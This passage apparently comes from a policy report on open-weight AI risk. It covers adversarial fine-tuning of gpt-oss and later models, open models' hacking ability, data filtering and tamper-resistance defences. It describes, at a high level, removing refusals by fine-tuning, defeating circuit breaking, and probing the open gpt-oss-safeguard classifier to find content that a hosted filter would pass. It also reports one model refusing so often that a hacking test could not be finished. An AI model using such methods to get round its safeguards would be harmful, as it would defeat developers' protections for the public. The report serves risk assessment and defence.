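The same reader also expected gpt-oss to be hard to fine-tune, because it behaved strangely when inputs differed even slightly from its usual format. OpenAI removed nearly all the refusals without lowering the model's scores on general tests, which suggests that fine-tuning it is not hard, at least for a skilled team.

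According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests and thought the release made the world safer on balance. But Greenblatt also gave about a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have been High after all. These views are compatible, because a model can reach High without anyone using it in an attack, and its benefits may outweigh the added risk.

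## Whether the gpt-oss argument has held since release

Greenblatt's 25% was a guess about what people would conclude once they had more evidence. Most of the evidence since August 2025 comes from newer and stronger open models, so it bears on gpt-oss only indirectly. It still helps test whether OpenAI's fine-tuning brought out nearly all the dangerous ability an attacker could, and whether a model no more capable than o3 is below High capability. OpenAI's absolute argument depended on both claims. Wallace and colleagues also hoped that other developers would adopt their method.

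### Whether OpenAI's fine-tuning came close to the limit

OpenAI's training on hacking exercises barely raised gpt-oss's scores, but further training seems to have done much more for another open model. The Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced its successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. The two share a base model, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.AI as writing that "every gain comes from post-training". According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. Two leading hosted models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored lower. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to develop attacks on real flaws, only those two did better in Z.AI's comparison.

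The research group Epoch AI then tried GLM-5.3 on Firefox, whose developers had published fixes for some security flaws but had not yet sent the updates to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 used those fixes to build working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed one click from the victim. OpenAI had tested gpt-oss only on exercises and simulated networks.

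These results make it harder to generalise from OpenAI's null result. GLM-5.3 suggests that further training can improve a model's hacking as much as R1 showed it can improve mathematics. The results do not show that gpt-oss has similar hidden abilities, because Z.AI can build a leading model from scratch, which OpenAI's assumed attacker could not, and because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily with reinforcement learning, which may have left less to gain.

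OpenAI had blamed most of gpt-oss's failures on poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which better general training can fix. Later open models seem to be more competent agents. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, the open-weight GLM-5.2 on average kept pace with Anthropic's hosted Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. The network had no active defenders, so it was easier to attack than a well-protected real one. But AISI did nothing special to bring out more ability and thought its results slightly underestimated the open models.

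AISI also estimated that, at advertised prices, a full run would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI had calculated that the modified gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of its hardest hacking challenges. The tasks and model were different, but 367 runs at $1.19 would cost about $437. For an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts, the risk of detection may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

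Fine-tuning is also only one way to change what a model can do. Casper and colleagues list others, such as merging models, deleting some of the weights, and training on another model's outputs, and note that worst-case research has mostly examined fine-tuning. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, so its study provides little evidence about what these other methods, alone or combined, might add to gpt-oss.

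### Open models overtake o3

Even when gpt-oss was released, o3 was no longer OpenAI's most worrying model, since the company already treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. OpenAI still rated both models well below High in cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a new model, Astra, had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

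None of this changes o3's rating or gpt-oss's scores, but a developer could no longer defend a leading open model by showing that it is weaker than o3. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into an index of general capability, on which o3 scores 147.3 and gpt-oss-120b 140.8. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5 reached 148.2 in January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.0. The uncertainty ranges for o3 (144.2 to 154.3) and K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) overlap, and the index does not measure biological or hacking ability specifically. Still, a developer releasing a model like K2.6 would need direct evidence about those abilities, because it could not assume that o3's rating covered its model.

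The marginal argument for gpt-oss has grown stronger since its release. At the time, DeepSeek's R1-0528 (142.2) and a July 2025 version of Qwen 3 (145.8) already scored somewhat higher on Epoch AI's index, though within the margin of uncertainty. At the end of 2026, anyone looking for an open model to misuse has much better ones to choose from. This makes the August 2025 release look less consequential, but it offers little reassurance about open models as a group.

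### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of how long defenders have to prepare, which the NTIA calls the policymaking runway, depend on the test used. Epoch AI and AISI have each made estimates, and *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have questions that developers cannot see.

| Estimate | What the tests covered | Months behind |
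|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, with GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

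The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that open models look better on questions their developers could have prepared for. NIST found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind than DeepSeek's own results indicated, which fits that pattern. It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap in hacking has narrowed, but Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general capability has grown slightly.

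AISI based its estimate on two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need ten years of experience, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. On the long simulated attacks it was nearly seven months behind, though AISI gave this result less weight because it had fewer of them. CAISI also concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but that it was significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

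If open models stay six or seven months behind closed ones in hacking, a rough extrapolation puts an open model with Astra's abilities around March or April 2027. AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open developers will reproduce the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

There is less evidence for biology. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, so an attacker using it for similar work would not need to remove any refusals. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test.

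### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer that cannot stop people from retraining its model might still be able to make retraining slow and expensive. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing hazardous biology from the original training data would do this. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text, and then tried to add the missing knowledge to the filtered models through further training.

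The filter worked in two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms that often appear in papers on risky biology, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small language model then screened the rest and removed those it classified as hazardous. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this second stage and dropped every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training data. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing that training did.

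The researchers measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless biology related to weapons. The test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that second version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

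The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the missing subjects, in 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). The models resisted throughout. Defences that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. It failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, from which the filtered models learned no hazardous biology.

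This is good evidence that missing knowledge is harder to restore than refusals are to remove. It also somewhat supports OpenAI's guess that attackers would get no quick gains from training gpt-oss on more biology, although O'Brien and colleagues used much smaller models that had not learned to follow instructions.

The researchers acknowledged that the whole attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. They thought finding good training data might be the larger obstacle, because the WMDP dataset cost over $200,000 to make and truly dangerous data should be harder to assemble. But nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need. For some models, useful data is already public. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) covers models that generate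 biological sequences, and assumes that attackers will fine-tune them on public biological datasets.

The filtered models could also use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, and they answered well when the researchers placed a paper's abstract before the question. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This is a serious weakness for a model like gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to browse the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search engine could find the same text without a model, so the uplift may be small. That argument is weaker for a novice who can find a paper but cannot understand it.

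Researchers also tried teaching models false biology, hoping this would be harder to correct than ignorance. It worked no better than filtering and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

### Why OpenAI's filtering seemed to do so little

OpenAI had found no clear effect from cutting several of its biology datasets roughly in half. This can be reconciled with the result from O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove all the relevant documents and accepted the loss of many harmless ones. If a fact appears in 100 documents, halving the data still leaves about 50 of them. OpenAI also removed hazardous material with a filter it had built for GPT-4o, but Wallace and colleagues mention only the halving as a difference between gpt-oss and o4-mini, their comparison model. If o4-mini's data went through a similar filter, the comparison doesn't test how well that filter worked.

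Casper and colleagues, including both *Deep Ignorance* lead authors, conclude that filtering can work but depends on details that developers seldom publish. It seems to work best for whole fields of science, and it does less for narrow topics or for tendencies, such as toxic language, that require no precise knowledge. Hacking is probably the more urgent case after GLM-5.3, but they are unsure whether filtering can help there, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

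Other ways of making models resist tampering have made less progress. Their developers often report that these methods withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them, and the more resistant methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. An attacker with enough data and training can undo any of them, so the realistic aim is to make the attack tedious. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, adds that a low benchmark score after applying such a method does not prove the hazardous ability has gone.

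### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI had an occasion to repeat its own test on 29 October 2025, when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models fine-tuned from the two original gpt-oss models. The new models classify content according to a written policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The forum writes down its rules, and the model reasons about whether each post breaks them and gives a verdict.

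OpenAI relied on its August study instead of running a new one for gpt-oss-safeguard. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) concludes that the earlier worst-case estimates still apply because OpenAI trained the new models without any additional biology or cybersecurity data. This is reasonable, since someone who wants a dangerous model gains nothing by starting from a content classifier when the original gpt-oss is free to download. However, any mistake in the August estimates carries over, and the same reasoning would not cover a derivative trained on a lot of new science or code. OpenAI did test how the new models behave as chatbots, because people could use them that way even though it advised against it.

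Releasing gpt-oss-safeguard may carry a different risk that tests of biology and hacking skill would not detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of a method that OpenAI uses in its internal Safety Reasoner, which checks the output of hosted products such as ChatGPT Agent. In principle, someone could practise on the open model until they found content it wrongly approved, then try that content on the hosted service. How often this would work is unknown, and the risk has to be weighed against the benefit to small websites that could not build such a tool.

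### Whether other developers repeated the test

Casper and colleagues checked how many developers reported precautions of this kind. They selected the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads, as of 15 October 2025, among those that had released a general model that year. They read the documentation for each organisation's most popular 2025 model. The models included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, gpt-oss and Z.AI's GLM-4.5, and others from companies such as NVIDIA, IBM and Microsoft.

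| Precaution | Models, out of ten, whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist modification | 0 |
| Testing modified versions | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Methods for tracing copies and derivatives | 0 |

Casper and colleagues did not mean their count as a scorecard. A developer may have taken precautions without writing about them, and the count does not measure how good the precautions were. They also wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests done before release. Google's comment to the NTIA about the first Gemma is an earlier example, although it gave no scores. Meta added a similar test to its framework in April 2026, after Casper and colleagues had published, but gave no results from one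 when it announced Muse Spark Open.

Casper and colleagues think companies have little incentive to do this work because it is expensive and even a successful defence works only up to a point. Without a standard test, developers could also build superficial safeguards that do well on whichever attacks they choose to report.

Alibaba's documentation for Qwen3 had a few sentences on selecting data for safety and nothing on modified versions, though the company published a separate filter, Qwen3Guard. In 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, The Next Web reported. Both filters have the same limits as Llama Guard. Neither Mistral nor Moonshot was among the ten organisations in the count. AISI planned to test the hacking ability of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, but only after the weights were public,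 too late for the result to affect the decision to release them.

Z.AI has been inconsistent. It helped write Tse and colleagues' framework for managing open-weight risk, yet according to The Next Web, it published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. It was more careful with GLM-5.3. Axios reported that Z.AI at first gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, and Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that it delayed publishing the weights while it finished its safety work. By mid-October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking. Such a delay gives defenders a head start and lets a developer learn from early users, but it reveals what a hostile fine-tuner could do only if someone tries that kind of fine-tuning before the weights are published.
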